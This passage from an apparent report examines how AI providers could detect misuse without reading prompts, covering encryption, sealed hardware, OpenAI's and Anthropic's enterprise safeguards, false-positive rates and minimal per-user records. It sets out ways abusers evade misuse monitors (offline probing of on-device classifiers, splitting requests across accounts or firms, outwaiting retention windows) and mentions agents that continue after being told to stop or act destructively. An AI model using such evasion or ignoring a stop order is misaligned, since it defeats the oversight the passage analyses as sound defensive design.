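Banks have made little use of such methods outside competitions and trials. In *Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing across Financial Institutions*, Rohloff and Alexandru (2024) name projects with the US Treasury, the UK's data protection regulator and Mastercard, all run on the platform of their own company, Duality. They describe these as real uses but give no figures for money recovered or suspects found. As vendors, they have reason to be optimistic, yet they call participation by banks "still scarce".

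The obstacle they identify is commercial. American and European laws already allow banks to share some information about suspicious activity, and encryption lets them search each other's data without reading it. Banks still hold back because they regard the data as their own property and fear that competitors will learn something from it. Cryptography reduces that fear only as far as bank managers trust it, and even a perfect protocol reveals its result. If a bank learns that a rival also suspects one of its customers, it learns that the customer banks elsewhere.

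Cloud providers would probably be at least as reluctant as banks. A few very large customers account for much of the demand for AI chips, and rival providers would like to know where they buy. But governments could offer cloud providers a stronger incentive than they have offered banks. The exemption in the 2024 proposal could have spared cooperating providers much of their KYC paperwork.

Li and colleagues raise another problem, which better participation would not solve. Transaction data can show that money moved quickly or that its origin is unclear, but neither is a crime in itself, so investigators have to connect it to an offense such as tax evasion or drug trafficking. Purchases of computing power are similar. A buyer of 1.2 × 10^26 operations could be an AI laboratory, a weather service or a video company, and it has probably broken no rule unless its owner is in an embargoed country.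 Cloud providers would still have to ask the buyer what the computing was for, and a regulator would want someone to keep the answer.

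## Can a prompt be checked for misuse without anyone reading it?

A cloud provider can start from a customer's name, but most forbidden prompts, like the fraudster's many different legal letters, are not on any list. A banned question of ten words, with four possible substitutes for each word, has 5^10 versions, or nearly ten million. Private matching could search a list of that size in about a second, but the list would miss the same question in Turkish, with one extra word, or rewritten as a scene from a novel.

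Checking prompts without a human reader requires a classifier, which developers often build from a language model. OpenAI built Privacy Filter this way. This small program marks names, account numbers and passwords in a text. Its engineers took a trained language model, replaced the part that predicts words with one that assigns labels, and trained the result on public and synthetic examples. The same method, used with examples of malware requests, produces a classifier that can recognize such requests even in wordings that were not in its training examples.

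Both the misuse classifier and the model that writes the answer have to process the whole prompt. Hiding the prompt from the classifier does little for privacy if the company's chatbot then processes it in readable form on the company's servers. A private checking method is therefore of limited use unless it is also fast enough to run the chatbot.

### Calculating with hidden numbers

Homomorphic encryption and secure multi-party computation (MPC) can, in principle, run any classifier on text that no party can read. The difficulty is the kind of arithmetic neural networks need.

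A network turns the text into numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights set during training, adds up the products, and then applies a non-linear step. The simplest such step replaces negative results with zero. Without these steps, a hundred layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum, which is too simple to distinguish a thriller from a murder plan.

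The weighted sum is easy to compute on hidden numbers. Suppose two servers, run by separate organizations, both know the weights. The user's text is represented by the numbers 6 and 2, and their device splits each into two random-looking parts, as the cloud providers did with their sales. Arithmetic again wraps around at 100, and results above 50 stand for negative numbers, so 98 means −2.

| | Server A | Server B | Sum of both |
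|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 41 | 65 | 6 |
| Second input | 88 | 14 | 2 |
| 3 × first − 5 × second | 83 | 25 | 8 |
| 2 × second − first | 35 | 63 | 98, meaning −2 |

Each server worked out its own column without contacting the other, and the sums are right. The non-linear step should now keep the 8 and turn the −2 into zero. Server A cannot do that alone, because its 35 could belong to a positive or a negative number depending on what B has. The servers have to compare the hidden digits jointly, exchanging messages as they go, for every number in every layer. BERT, a 2018 language model that developers have used to build many classifiers, applies one of its non-linear steps 4.7 million times to a text of 128 tokens (words or pieces of words).

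Homomorphic encryption also handles non-linear steps poorly, but for a different reason. It lets a server add and multiply encrypted numbers but not check whether one is negative. Engineers therefore approximate non-linear steps with formulas that use only addition and multiplication. Each multiplication adds a little noise to the encrypted numbers, and the server has to refresh them before the noise makes the result unreadable. This refresh, called bootstrapping, is slow. Language models also use divisions and exponentials, which need even longer formulas.

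*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) puts the overhead of both techniques at 100 to 10,000 times the ordinary computation. A classifier that normally takes 20 milliseconds would need between 2 seconds and about 3 minutes. A chatbot answer that normally takes 10 seconds would need between about 17 minutes and 28 hours.

*Secure Transformer Inference Made Non-interactive* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) ran a BERT model on encrypted input in 37 seconds using graphics processors. *PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) divided the numbers among three servers and needed about five minutes for each token from LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights. At that speed, a 300-token answer would take 25 hours. Protocols have improved since then, but the models that people now pay for are also far larger. A company could run a small classifier this way on a few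 sensitive messages, but not the chatbot itself.

Homomorphic encryption also gives the misuse score to the user instead of the provider. The user usually holds the only key, so the provider computes an encrypted score that it cannot read and sends it back. A dishonest user can then decrypt "malware, 0.97" and report 0.02. Splitting the numbers between two servers avoids this because the servers can combine their parts of the final score and nothing else, but the user must trust them not to combine the rest.

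### Sealing the machine instead

A trusted execution environment (TEE) lets ordinary software process the prompt in readable form inside a sealed area that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. The processor uses a key that stays in the chip to encrypt whatever that software writes to memory, so an administrator who copies the memory can't read it.

The products differ in how much they seal. Intel's older SGX seals selected parts of a program. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP seal a whole virtual machine (a software imitation of a complete computer), so a company can move an existing service inside with few changes, but there is more code that could contain a flaw. Large models run on graphics processors, which therefore need protection too. Forough and colleagues single out Nvidia's H100, whose confidential mode protects the model's weights and the user's data in the graphics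 chip's own memory. In older designs, data lost their protection when they left the main processor.

The seal alone does not show a customer which software is inside, and the provider could have sealed a program that copies every prompt to a file. With remote attestation, the chip computes a fingerprint of the software the machine has started and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. Anyone can check the signature and compare the fingerprint with the one they expected.

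A small company called sol pbc, which makes a private journal app, has published the procedure its app follows when a user's computer is too weak to run the app's model. jer and extro (2026), in *confidential processing*, describe the checks that the app makes before it contacts a model on Microsoft's cloud. Combined with the path of a prompt that Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, sets out, the exchange goes like this:

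1. The app asks the remote machine for evidence and sends neither a password nor any content yet.
2. The machine returns a report signed with AMD's key, a fresh signed statement of what it loaded when it started, and separate evidence from the Nvidia graphics chip.
3. The app checks the signatures against the manufacturers' own certificates and refuses any processor whose built-in software is older than a set minimum.
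4. It compares the fingerprints with values fixed in the app itself. The app is open source, so the company cannot change what it accepts without publishing a new release.
5. If any test fails, the app sends nothing and has no fallback. If all succeed, it encrypts the user's text for that one machine.
6. Inside the seal, a small program called a proxy decrypts the text and hands it to the model on the graphics chip. The answer returns the same way.

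A reseller or another app may pass the encrypted prompt along without being able to read it. Miller adds that public logs can preserve the signed certificates, so an auditor can find out later which software ran on a given day. If the attested program contains no instruction to store prompts, the customer has evidence for what a zero data retention (ZDR) contract only promises.

Running a language model in a TEE slows it down little enough to ignore for most purposes. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) measured a slowdown below 7 percent for most typical requests, and close to zero for the largest model they tested. The slowdown comes mainly from encrypting data as it moves between the main processor and the graphics chip. A large model spends most of its time calculating inside the graphics chip, so encryption slows it less. The researchers had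 ties to Phala, which sells sealed computing, but even if the true slowdown were several times larger, a TEE would still be much faster than the cryptographic methods.

### What a sealed check lets out

Once a prompt is readable inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a misuse classifier can run there beside the chatbot at its usual speed and accuracy. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, describe a TEE as a black box that conceals everything by default and reveals selected data to selected people. The main question for a misuse check is therefore which data to reveal, and to whom.

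The strictest choice is to reveal nothing to the company. The classifier stops a forbidden request and the user sees a refusal, but no record exists. The user can then reword the request and try again as often as the service allows, and the company cannot ban the account because it does not know about the attempts.

A looser design releases a short signal, such as one of 16 categories and one of four levels of severity. That makes 64 possible signals, or six bits, whereas even a short prompt contains thousands of bits. Nobody could reconstruct the prompt from six bits, but the signal can still be damaging if it links a named employee to "weapons, severe".

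A customer who wants to be sure that only the signal gets out has to know about two pieces of software: the gate that limits the signal to its fixed format, and the classifier. The gate can be short, and the provider can publish it in full. Publishing the classifier is a problem because an abuser could download it and practice against it. The provider could publish only the classifier's fingerprint, which would prove that every customer gets the same classifier and that it hasn't changed since yesterday, but would not show what it flags. A classifier that secretly put union organizers in the "weapons" category would still pass attestation. Apple's critics had the same worry about a list of scrambled image hashes.

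The seal also protects data only inside the machine. Forough and colleagues stress this limit for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by using other software. If a sealed agent searches the web or opens a customer database, the search engine and the database receive what it sends them and may keep their own logs. The seal also doesn't help if the software inside it has a security flaw or the operator leaves the protection switched off, as two small providers discovered in November 2026.

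### Services that already work this way

Apple brought the approach to a mass market with Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024. The system handles Apple Intelligence requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. The device encrypts each request only for particular servers whose software appears in a public log. The servers discard the request after answering. They have no general logging system, and the only log entries and measurements that can leave them are of types Apple specified in advance. An outside company relays the traffic, so Apple does not see the sender's internet address.

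Meta followed in 2025 with Private Processing, which lets WhatsApp users have an AI model summarize unread messages or help write new ones. Sending messages to an ordinary server would have broken WhatsApp's promise of end-to-end encryption. Meta uses sealed virtual machines with Nvidia graphics chips and lets out limited reliability logs, such as error messages. Google announced Private AI Compute in November 2025. It runs Gemini models on Google's own chips for Pixel phone features, such as suggestions based on what the user is doing. The essay *private ai clouds are the future of inference* explains that the data is supposed to stay out of reach even if the provider has root access, which means full administrative control of the server.

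All three companies presented these services as privacy features. The models can refuse a request inside the sealed system, but the launch announcements describe no signal that would tell the company about a user's misuse. The companies lost little by omitting one, because the services mostly summarize and rewrite things for a phone's owner, and few people would use them to plan a cyberattack. The services show that sealed processing works for very large numbers of users, but not how to catch the rare dangerous one.

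OpenAI is trying to keep business customers' prompts private while still checking them for misuse. It introduced Private Inference at its developer conference on 29 September 2026 and began a pilot with a small group of customers on 25 November. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* that prompts and responses stay encrypted outside attested hardware, and that OpenAI is still adding the hardware it needs for a wider release and has given no date for one. OpenAI pairs Private Inference with Private Safety Processing, which checks for misuse across requests.

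When that check finds a risk, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI receives the alert's category and severity, which it uses to decide whether to act against the account, but its staff do not see the text. Customers who store their content with OpenAI hold the encryption keys, and OpenAI's staff have no copy of them.

Encryption keys held by the customer protect stored text, but a machine has to decrypt that text before a classifier can check it. If that machine is an ordinary server, an administrator with enough access could copy the text at that moment, even if the company's rules forbid it. OpenAI's August announcement left open whether the safety check would run in sealed hardware. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads the OpenAI team that builds these systems, argues that confidential computing and attestation can support strong safeguards without routine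 human access to data. Tetali also lists what remains difficult, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Each new version of a sealed program has a new fingerprint, so if a company updates the program within hours to respond to a new attack, customers have to accept a version that nobody outside the company has had time to examine.

Private Safety Processing does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. Processing is sealed when an iPhone owner asks Apple's cloud to summarize an email, or when a bank uses OpenAI's pilot. Someone on a consumer plan who asks ChatGPT about a medical test gets neither sealed processing nor the private misuse check.

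### Running the check on the user's device

A provider can run the classifier on the user's phone or laptop instead of hiding the prompt from its own machine. The device scores each prompt before sending anything, and the provider learns only that the prompt passed. Classifiers can be small enough for this. Privacy Filter, for example, runs on the user's own computer so people can remove private details from a text before sharing it.

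Privacy Filter's users have no reason to sabotage it, because it works for them. Someone trying to misuse an AI does have a reason to sabotage a misuse check, and if the check runs on their own computer, they can change the program to skip the classifier or alter its result from "blocked" to "passed". The provider would receive the same message from a modified device as from an unmodified one.

A user can study the classifier without changing it, as programmers did with Apple's NeuralHash. On a laptop without an internet connection, an abuser can try 100,000 wordings overnight, see the exact score for each, and send only the one that scores lowest, whereas the provider might notice each attempt if the classifier ran on its server.

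Cryptography can prevent some of this. Allen and colleagues describe verifiable computing, in which one party proves that it carried out a calculation correctly and the other checks the proof with much less work than the calculation took. With a zero-knowledge proof, the user's device could show that the agreed classifier scored a prompt below the limit without revealing the prompt. The proof would also have to be tied to the encrypted prompt the device sends, because otherwise the user could prove that a harmless prompt passed and then send a harmful one. Producing such proofs for a neural network takes a great deal of computing, and they don't stop the user from testing prompts against the classifier offline.

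A cheaper safeguard is for the provider to require phones to attest to their own software and refuse any that fail the test. This works where people use a company's app on a locked phone, but it is of little use for customers whose own software sends requests from rented servers, which is how most business customers work.

Checking prompts on the user's device works better for employees than for the public. An employer controls its work laptops, can stop staff from altering the software, and has its own reasons to want to know if an employee is using an AI model to steal from it. Members of the public control their own devices, so a check there would mainly catch people who didn't know about it or didn't mind it.

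### Ten million conversations and a hundred offenders

With any of these methods, the classifier makes the same mistakes as it would in an open check. If offenses are rarer than the one in 10,000 in the earlier example, an even larger share of the flags will be on innocent people.

Suppose a provider handles 10 million conversations, of which 100 are prohibited. Its classifier catches 95 percent of the prohibited ones and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest. It therefore flags 95 prohibited conversations and about 10,000 legitimate ones. Although the classifier is right about 99.9 percent of all conversations, about 99 percent of its flags are wrong, because only one conversation in 100,000 is prohibited.

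An error rate of 0.1 percent is also optimistic for a cautious system. At 5 percent, Anthropic's upper figure for how often the Fable 5 safeguards are triggered, 10 million sessions would produce 500,000 flags. A provider can reduce false flags by raising the score at which its classifier flags a session, but it will then also miss some of the 95 offenders.

A provider that keeps only the matches would keep 10,095 of the 10 million conversations here, so 99.9 percent would leave no trace. But 99 percent of the conversations it kept would come from people who had done nothing wrong. Many would be people whose legitimate prompts resemble forbidden ones, such as a poison-center doctor, a security researcher, a crime novelist, or a woman asking how her husband might be tracking her phone. The file would contain the text of their sensitive questions.

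A second check on the flagged conversations helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. If it is equally accurate, it confirms 95 percent of the 95 real offenses, or about 90, and wrongly confirms 0.1 percent of the 10,000 false flags, or 10. Nine in ten of the remaining conversations are then real offenses, but the second check misses about five that the first one caught.

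Independence is hard to come by. The second classifier may well be built on a similar language model and trained on similar examples, and the toxicologist's question will look suspicious to both for the same reasons. The result depends almost entirely on how often the second check repeats the first one's mistakes:

| Share of false flags that the second check repeats | Innocent conversations left | Real offenses left | Share of remaining flags that are right |
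|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent (independent) | 10 | 90 | 90 percent |
| 1 percent | 100 | 90 | 47 percent |
| 10 percent | 1,000 | 90 | 8 percent |
| 50 percent | 5,000 | 90 | 2 percent |

A provider would do better to use a different kind of check the second time. A much larger model could read the whole conversation and reason about its likely purpose, whereas the first classifier only scores a passage. Even if the larger model cost 100 times as much per conversation as the first classifier, it would add only about 10 percent to the screening bill, because it would see one conversation in a thousand.

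Today a person usually does the second check. At three minutes each, 10,095 conversations would take one reviewer about 500 hours, or 13 working weeks, nearly all of it spent reading the private messages of innocent people. Under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI cannot do this review. It has only a category and a severity to act on, so it cannot tell the doctor from the poisoner. The customer can still read the conversations, which works for a hospital whose compliance office knows the doctor. But if the customer is the offender, OpenAI cannot rely on the customer's report that everything is in order.

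A sealed environment could also hold the first classifier's flags until the larger model had examined them, then discard the conversations that model cleared before anyone outside learned of the flags or any outside database recorded them. If the two models' errors were independent, 100 flags would leave the environment instead of 10,095. An ordinary server can run the same two steps, but its users would have to trust that the roughly 10,000 cleared conversations had been deleted.

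Small error rates also add up for each person. Someone who has three conversations a day with a chatbot has about 1,100 in a year. If 0.1 percent of conversations are wrongly flagged, and the errors are spread evenly across users, that person has a two-in-three chance of being wrongly flagged at least once that year. An independent second check would cut the chance to about one in 900. If the second check repeated a tenth of the first one's mistakes, the chance would be about one in ten, and higher for the toxicologist.

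## Can misuse spread over many requests be found without a log?

The hardest objection to match-and-discard is that a classifier that examines prompts one at a time, even in sealed hardware, can't find misuse that looks harmless in each prompt. In OpenAI's example, the two questions are about software weaknesses and remote access, and thousands of system administrators ask about one or the other as part of their jobs. A provider has reason to worry only if it sees that one user has asked both, but if it discards every prompt that breaks no rule, it will have deleted the first before the second arrives.

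Research supports the objection. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) found that people can get effective help with dangerous tasks through requests that each look benign, and pointed to defenses that keep some information between requests as a remedy. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that someone can combine several models for a harmful purpose even if each model is safe by itself. If different companies run those models, even a complete log at one company doesn't show the whole task.

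OpenAI lists other cases, such as users who repeatedly probe its safeguards, coordinate through several accounts or disguise threats as routine research. It adds that even without a malicious user, an AI agent working on a long task may continue after its user has told it to stop, and only comparing later steps with earlier ones would reveal that.

### Why some memory is necessary

A check that keeps nothing between requests must give a request the same verdict whatever came before it. Suppose a service has a million users. In a given month, 1% ask about weaknesses in some piece of software and 1% ask about remote access. Among ordinary users, asking one question doesn't make someone more or less likely to ask the other. Another 20 users are planning a break-in and ask both.

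A check without memory can flag all 19,920 people who ask either question, 20 of whom are planning a break-in, or it can flag nobody and miss all 20. It can't single out the 20 because they ask the same questions as everyone else.

Now suppose the provider keeps two yes-or-no marks for each user, one for each topic, and flags only users who have both. It flags the 20 offenders and about 100 others who happened to ask both questions. About one in six flagged users is an offender, compared with one in a thousand before. The marks for a million users take up 250 kilobytes. With a third topic that is just as common, only about one innocent user would have all three marks.

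These figures make the method look more accurate than it would be, because real questions are correlated. An administrator who asks about software weaknesses is much more likely than a florist to ask about remote access, so far more than 100 innocent people would have both marks. The logic still holds. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, makes the same point in a Chinese trade report, CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), saying that a system can't detect behavior over time unless it keeps something over time.

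Two marks per user are much less data than a month of everyone's prompts, but the provider has to choose the topics in advance. If it learns in May that a third topic matters, it can't find out who asked about it in April. A full log lets investigators decide later what to look for, and any smaller record limits that choice.

### How little is enough

The smallest useful memory is a counter, such as the number of requests from an account that the safeguards refused today. Suppose a legitimate user sends 100 requests a day and the safeguards wrongly refuse one in 1,000. That user gets one refusal every ten days on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of ten refusals in one day is less than one in a million billion. An attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt would exceed ten refusals within minutes, as long as the safeguards refuse most of them.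 Anthropic gives this kind of attack as its first example to justify its 30-day log, but a counter that the company deletes every midnight would often be enough to catch it. The errors aren't fully independent, though, so a toxicologist could get ten refusals in a morning of legitimate work.

A counter also misses people who spread their misuse over a long period. A running risk score covers more time. Each day the provider multiplies yesterday's score by 0.9 and adds a number for how suspicious today's requests looked. A user whose requests add 0.02 a day levels off at 0.2. A user who adds 0.3 a day would never trigger a check that reacts only to single days above 0.8, but their score passes 2 on the eleventh day. The provider keeps one number per person and can delete the text every evening.

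That number is hard to contest because nobody can reconstruct what produced it, and it can change how the service treats someone. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra, reports that the company trained the model to refuse more requests from users flagged as potentially high risk, including requests on topics with both harmless and harmful uses. A security researcher with a wrongly high score would get a less useful assistant and might never learn why.

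A counter or a score can connect different accounts only if the provider already knows that they belong together, for instance because they share a payment card. Embeddings can connect accounts without that knowledge. An embedding is a list of numbers, often more than a thousand, that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If 40 new accounts send differently worded versions of one request, the embeddings of those requests will be close together. Google's shingles can connect near-copies this way, but embeddings can also connect paraphrases.

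People can't read embeddings directly, but embeddings are nearly as sensitive as the text they encode. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) describes a model trained to turn embeddings back into words. It recovered 92 percent of 32-token texts exactly and extracted patients' full names from the embeddings of clinical notes. Longer texts are harder to recover, but a typical question to a chatbot is short. A provider that deletes prompts but keeps their embeddings therefore still has much of the sensitive information.

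A provider could also keep a one-sentence summary of each conversation, such as "asked how much of a heart drug would be fatal". A large model can read a month of these summaries and judge whether together they suggest a harmful plan, which it can't do from a numerical score. Of the small records a provider could keep, summaries are the best for judging intent but the worst for privacy, because a thief or a curious employee would find them more useful than the full transcripts.

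| What the provider keeps | What it can catch | What it reveals about a legitimate user |
|---|---|---|
| Counter of refusals | Rapid repeated attempts from one account | That safeguards stopped the user often, and when |
| Running risk score | Slow accumulation on one account | That software finds the user suspicious, without the reason |
| Marks for chosen topics | Combinations the provider thought of in advance | Which sensitive topics the user raised |
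| Embeddings | Similar requests across accounts | Much of the text, if the text is short |
| Short summaries | Plans that need judgment to recognize | The gist of every conversation |
| Full log | Anything, including attacks discovered later | Everything |

All of these are records, because the provider keeps them after the request ends. The smaller ones would fit easily inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), which could update a score after each request and release it only if it exceeds a limit. OpenAI and Anthropic both decided they need the text itself, and have changed where it is stored and who may read it.

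### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

Private Safety Processing analyzes related exchanges together, so they must be stored temporarily. For customers with zero data retention (ZDR), the exchanges stay on infrastructure the customer controls. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, ZDR customers who use the new system must set up this storage and meet further technical requirements. In August, OpenAI also said it was developing an option in which it would store the content, encrypted with keys the customer controls.

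When the analysis finds a risk, OpenAI learns only its category and severity. The customer gets the full alert and investigates using its own copy of the conversations. It can choose to share the relevant ones with OpenAI to dispute a decision to act against its account, explain legitimate activity, or help investigate confirmed abuse. So a customer has to give up some privacy to argue its case. For a law firm that may be impossible, because the conversation that would clear it may contain a client's privileged papers.

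OpenAI can also impose Private Retention with Private Safety Processing, formerly "Eyes Off", which keeps content in encrypted logs on OpenAI's machines instead of the customer's. The documentation doesn't specify who holds the encryption keys, so the customer-held keys in the August announcement may or may not apply. If OpenAI holds them, only company rules keep staff from reading the logs. It is also unclear how much content is stored. The general description refers to customer content without qualification, while a passage on one newer interface, which follows the same policy as OpenAI's main one, mentions "flagged content and a sample of requests". Storing a sample would be much better than storing a full log, but almost all the sampled requests would be innocent. The mode works with only three of the 28 interfaces the documentation lists.

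In August, OpenAI was testing Private Safety Processing with early customers and planned to begin the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. Its developer documentation now lists ZDR with Private Safety Processing among its standard data controls and refers customers to the white paper and a setup guide. Customers still need OpenAI's approval for ZDR itself.

OpenAI's main argument for the design is that customers such as banks and hospitals owe confidentiality to their clients and patients, and that rules forcing them to hand over content for monitoring conflict with this duty. OpenAI also argues that context helps innocent users, since a series of requests can show that a suspicious-looking one is part of legitimate work. That is plausible, but the company gives no figures on how many false positives the added context removes.

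### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*, Anthropic announced its own design, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September 2026. It lets a customer keep its activity data in its own account at Amazon, Microsoft or Google, under its own encryption keys, access rules and audit logs. Anthropic's automated systems analyze a rolling window of that traffic, dropping the oldest data as new data comes in. They look for attempts to develop hacking or biological capabilities and for signs that someone has stolen or leaked a customer's login.

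Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the length of the window. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the 30-day requirement stays and only the location changes. With a 30-day window, two requests made five weeks apart can't be connected, so an attacker who waits long enough between requests could keep them from being linked even with this log.

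Flags go directly to the customer, whose own staff review them. A regulated company now has to staff the alert queue, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. If a bank's employees have 100,000 conversations a day and the software wrongly flags one in 1,000, the bank gets 100 false alerts a day, which take five hours to review at three minutes each. A large bank can handle that, but a small firm would find it hard without a security team.

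Storage in the customer's account, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options, so a company that chooses only the storage option may still be subject to human review by Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't charge for any of the options and says that none of them changes how its models behave. The cloud provider bills the customer for storing the data and each time software reads it or moves it out.

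Anthropic developed the design with banks, payment networks such as Visa and Mastercard, and software companies that build its models into their own products. One bank says in the announcement, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." According to Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, customers apply through a form, though applying doesn't guarantee access, and the company aimed to make the system broadly available in the fall. By 23 November, enterprise customers could store their own prompts and responses.

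Anthropic makes the same argument it made for the 30-day rule, that some misuse is visible only across sessions and accounts. It reports "substantial evidence of attempted misuse" in recent months, from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks in which agents acted destructively without direction. This evidence shows that misuse is common, but a counter or a topic mark might have caught some of it.

### What moving the log changes

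The two systems are close relatives, and the main differences lie in what the AI company learns when something goes wrong.

| | OpenAI, ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Where the text sits | Storage the customer controls | The customer's own cloud account, if it chooses that option |
| Who analyzes it | OpenAI's automated systems | Anthropic's automated systems |
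| Who gets the full alert | The customer | The customer |
| What the AI company's staff get | Category and severity | Not stated in the announcement |
| Who reviews flags | The customer | The customer |
| How the customer appeals | By choosing to share content | Not stated in the announcement |

OpenAI's design works better when the customer is the offender. If a front company rents access to plan a cyberattack, an alert sent only to that company warns the attacker. OpenAI would at least learn "hacking, severe" and could close the account. Anthropic may receive a similar signal, but its announcement mentions only the flags that go to customers. Both designs work best against a rogue employee or an outsider with a stolen login, because then the customer and the AI company both want to catch the offender.

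An attacker with stolen logins from three companies could do a third of the work through each. Each company's storage would then hold only a third of the trail, and software that analyzes each customer separately would never analyze the whole attack together. Neither announcement explains whether the analysis connects different customers. Secret-shared addition, which could total one buyer's computing across several clouds, could also total risk scores across companies without revealing the individual scores. But the companies would need a common label for the attacker, who appears in their records as three different employees.

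*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* distinguishes between promising that a company's employees can't see data and promising that its systems can't. Software has to decrypt text before it can analyze it, wherever the text is stored. In a post quoted by The Stack, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic said that monitoring happens "via automated systems we provide to you", which doesn't specify where those systems run or what they send back. When the DeepLearning.AI article appeared, OpenAI had not yet published its white paper, and neither company had published an independent audit or the criteria its software uses to decide that something is unsafe. The article adds that neither had addressed whether a court could gain access to logs on a customer's servers in a lawsuit against the AI company.

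Letting the business customer hold the log does protect it from its supplier. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI systems on puzzles they haven't seen before, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept the foundation's private questions for a month. If the foundation held the log itself, it would have less to fear, although its questions would still pass through Anthropic's software.

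The employee gains much less. Under the older form of ZDR, a company could use an AI model without anyone keeping the conversations. To use the newest models with these safeguards, the company has to store the conversations, so there may now be a log where there was none. An employee who asks about a pregnancy, a union or a manager's possible fraud leaves the question in storage that the employer controls. Anthropic advertises that customers control how the data is reviewed, and its announcement sets no limit on what else an employer may do with it.

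Many employers already monitor their staff's computers, so the change may be small in a bank. An employer could also limit the harm by letting only the monitoring software open the storage until an alert arrives. That would be the employer's choice, and employees would have to trust that it had done so. Gogia argues in CBINEWS that OpenAI's version of zero retention moves the work of investigation elsewhere without removing it. The record also still exists, but is kept elsewhere.

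The person most affected may not work for the customer. Some of Anthropic's business customers build its models into products for other companies, and Anthropic says it is working to support such products. In that case the software firm that built the product owns the log, and the people who typed the prompts may not know about the arrangement.

### Keeping only what groups do

Some systems remember patterns while trying to forget people. Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described in *Clio: Privacy-Preserving Insights into Real-World AI Use* (2024), was built to show what people use Claude for without employees reading conversations. It works in stages:

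1. A model reads each conversation and writes down some attributes, such as its topic and language, leaving out private details.
2. Software turns these short descriptions into embeddings and groups the ones that are close together.
3. A model writes a title and summary for each group, again with instructions to omit anything identifying.
4. The system drops groups with too few users or conversations, and a model checks the remaining summaries for private information.
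5. Analysts see the groups, for example "debugging web applications", and how large they are.

Clio has found coordination that broke Anthropic's rules even though no single conversation did. One group of conversations led Anthropic to a network of automated accounts that used similarly structured prompts to write spam for search engines. Clio also showed that Anthropic's classifiers had been flagging harmless conversations, including those of job seekers working on their résumés and people playing Dungeons & Dragons.

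Tamkin and colleagues gave Clio nearly 20,000 artificial conversations on known topics, and it reconstructed the mix of topics with 94 percent accuracy. To test privacy, they had a model grade the material at each stage for identifying details, which had almost disappeared by the final summaries. But the grading model might miss a detail that would identify someone to a colleague.

In *Urania: Differentially Private Insights into AI Use* (2025), Liu, Cohen and colleagues at Google tried to replace that judgment with a mathematical guarantee. Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change what a system publishes. If one person's conversations are swapped for someone else's, the probability of any given output may change by at most a factor of e^ε, where e is about 2.718 and ε is a number the designers choose. With ε = 1, what one person wrote can make an output at most about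 2.7 times as likely. Most versions, including Urania's, also allow a tiny extra probability of failure.

Urania does this by adding random noise when it forms groups and when it counts the keywords in them. A model then writes each group's summary from the remaining keywords, without seeing the conversations. With ε = 1, the standard method of adding noise typically shifts a count by one or two. This barely changes the count for a keyword that appears in 212 conversations, but makes a keyword that appears in only one indistinguishable from noise. Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a Clio-style system without the noise, and Urania leaked less about individual conversations in a simple test.

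Both systems begin with readable conversations, so they limit what they output but not what the provider has to process. They also do little to catch a person acting alone. If Clio's minimum group size were 100 users, the 20 people planning break-ins in the earlier example would never appear as a group. Lowering the minimum to 20 would reveal them, but also every other group of 20 people with an unusual problem. When Clio finds a spam network, Anthropic can act only if it has kept a link from the group to the accounts.

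Differential privacy makes it provably hard to name offenders without also naming innocent people. Suppose a company wanted a system with ε = 1 to name 95 percent of offenders. Each offender would then have a 5 percent chance of not being named. If that offender's conversations were swapped for innocent ones, that chance could rise to at most 2.7 times 5 percent, or about 14 percent. The system would therefore name an innocent person in the same position at least 86 percent of the time. With a much weaker guarantee, ε = 5, it would still have to name at least six innocent people in every 1,000, several times as many as the imperfect classifier in the earlier examples.

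## Can a provider exclude an abuser it cannot identify?

A provider can exclude an abuser without being able to identify any of its users. Most of the checks described so far end by flagging an account, so the provider has to know which customer sent each request. Since the 1980s, cryptographers have worked on systems in which the provider never learns who its users are but can still limit how much each one does and refuse to serve those who break its rules. The user holds an anonymous credential, a token proving that its holder passed some check, such as paying for a subscription, without revealing who the holder is.

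### Signing a token without seeing it

The basic tool is the blind signature, which David Chaum introduced in 1982. An issuer signs a customer's token without seeing it. When the customer later uses the token, the issuer recognizes its own signature but can't tell which customer it signed the token for.

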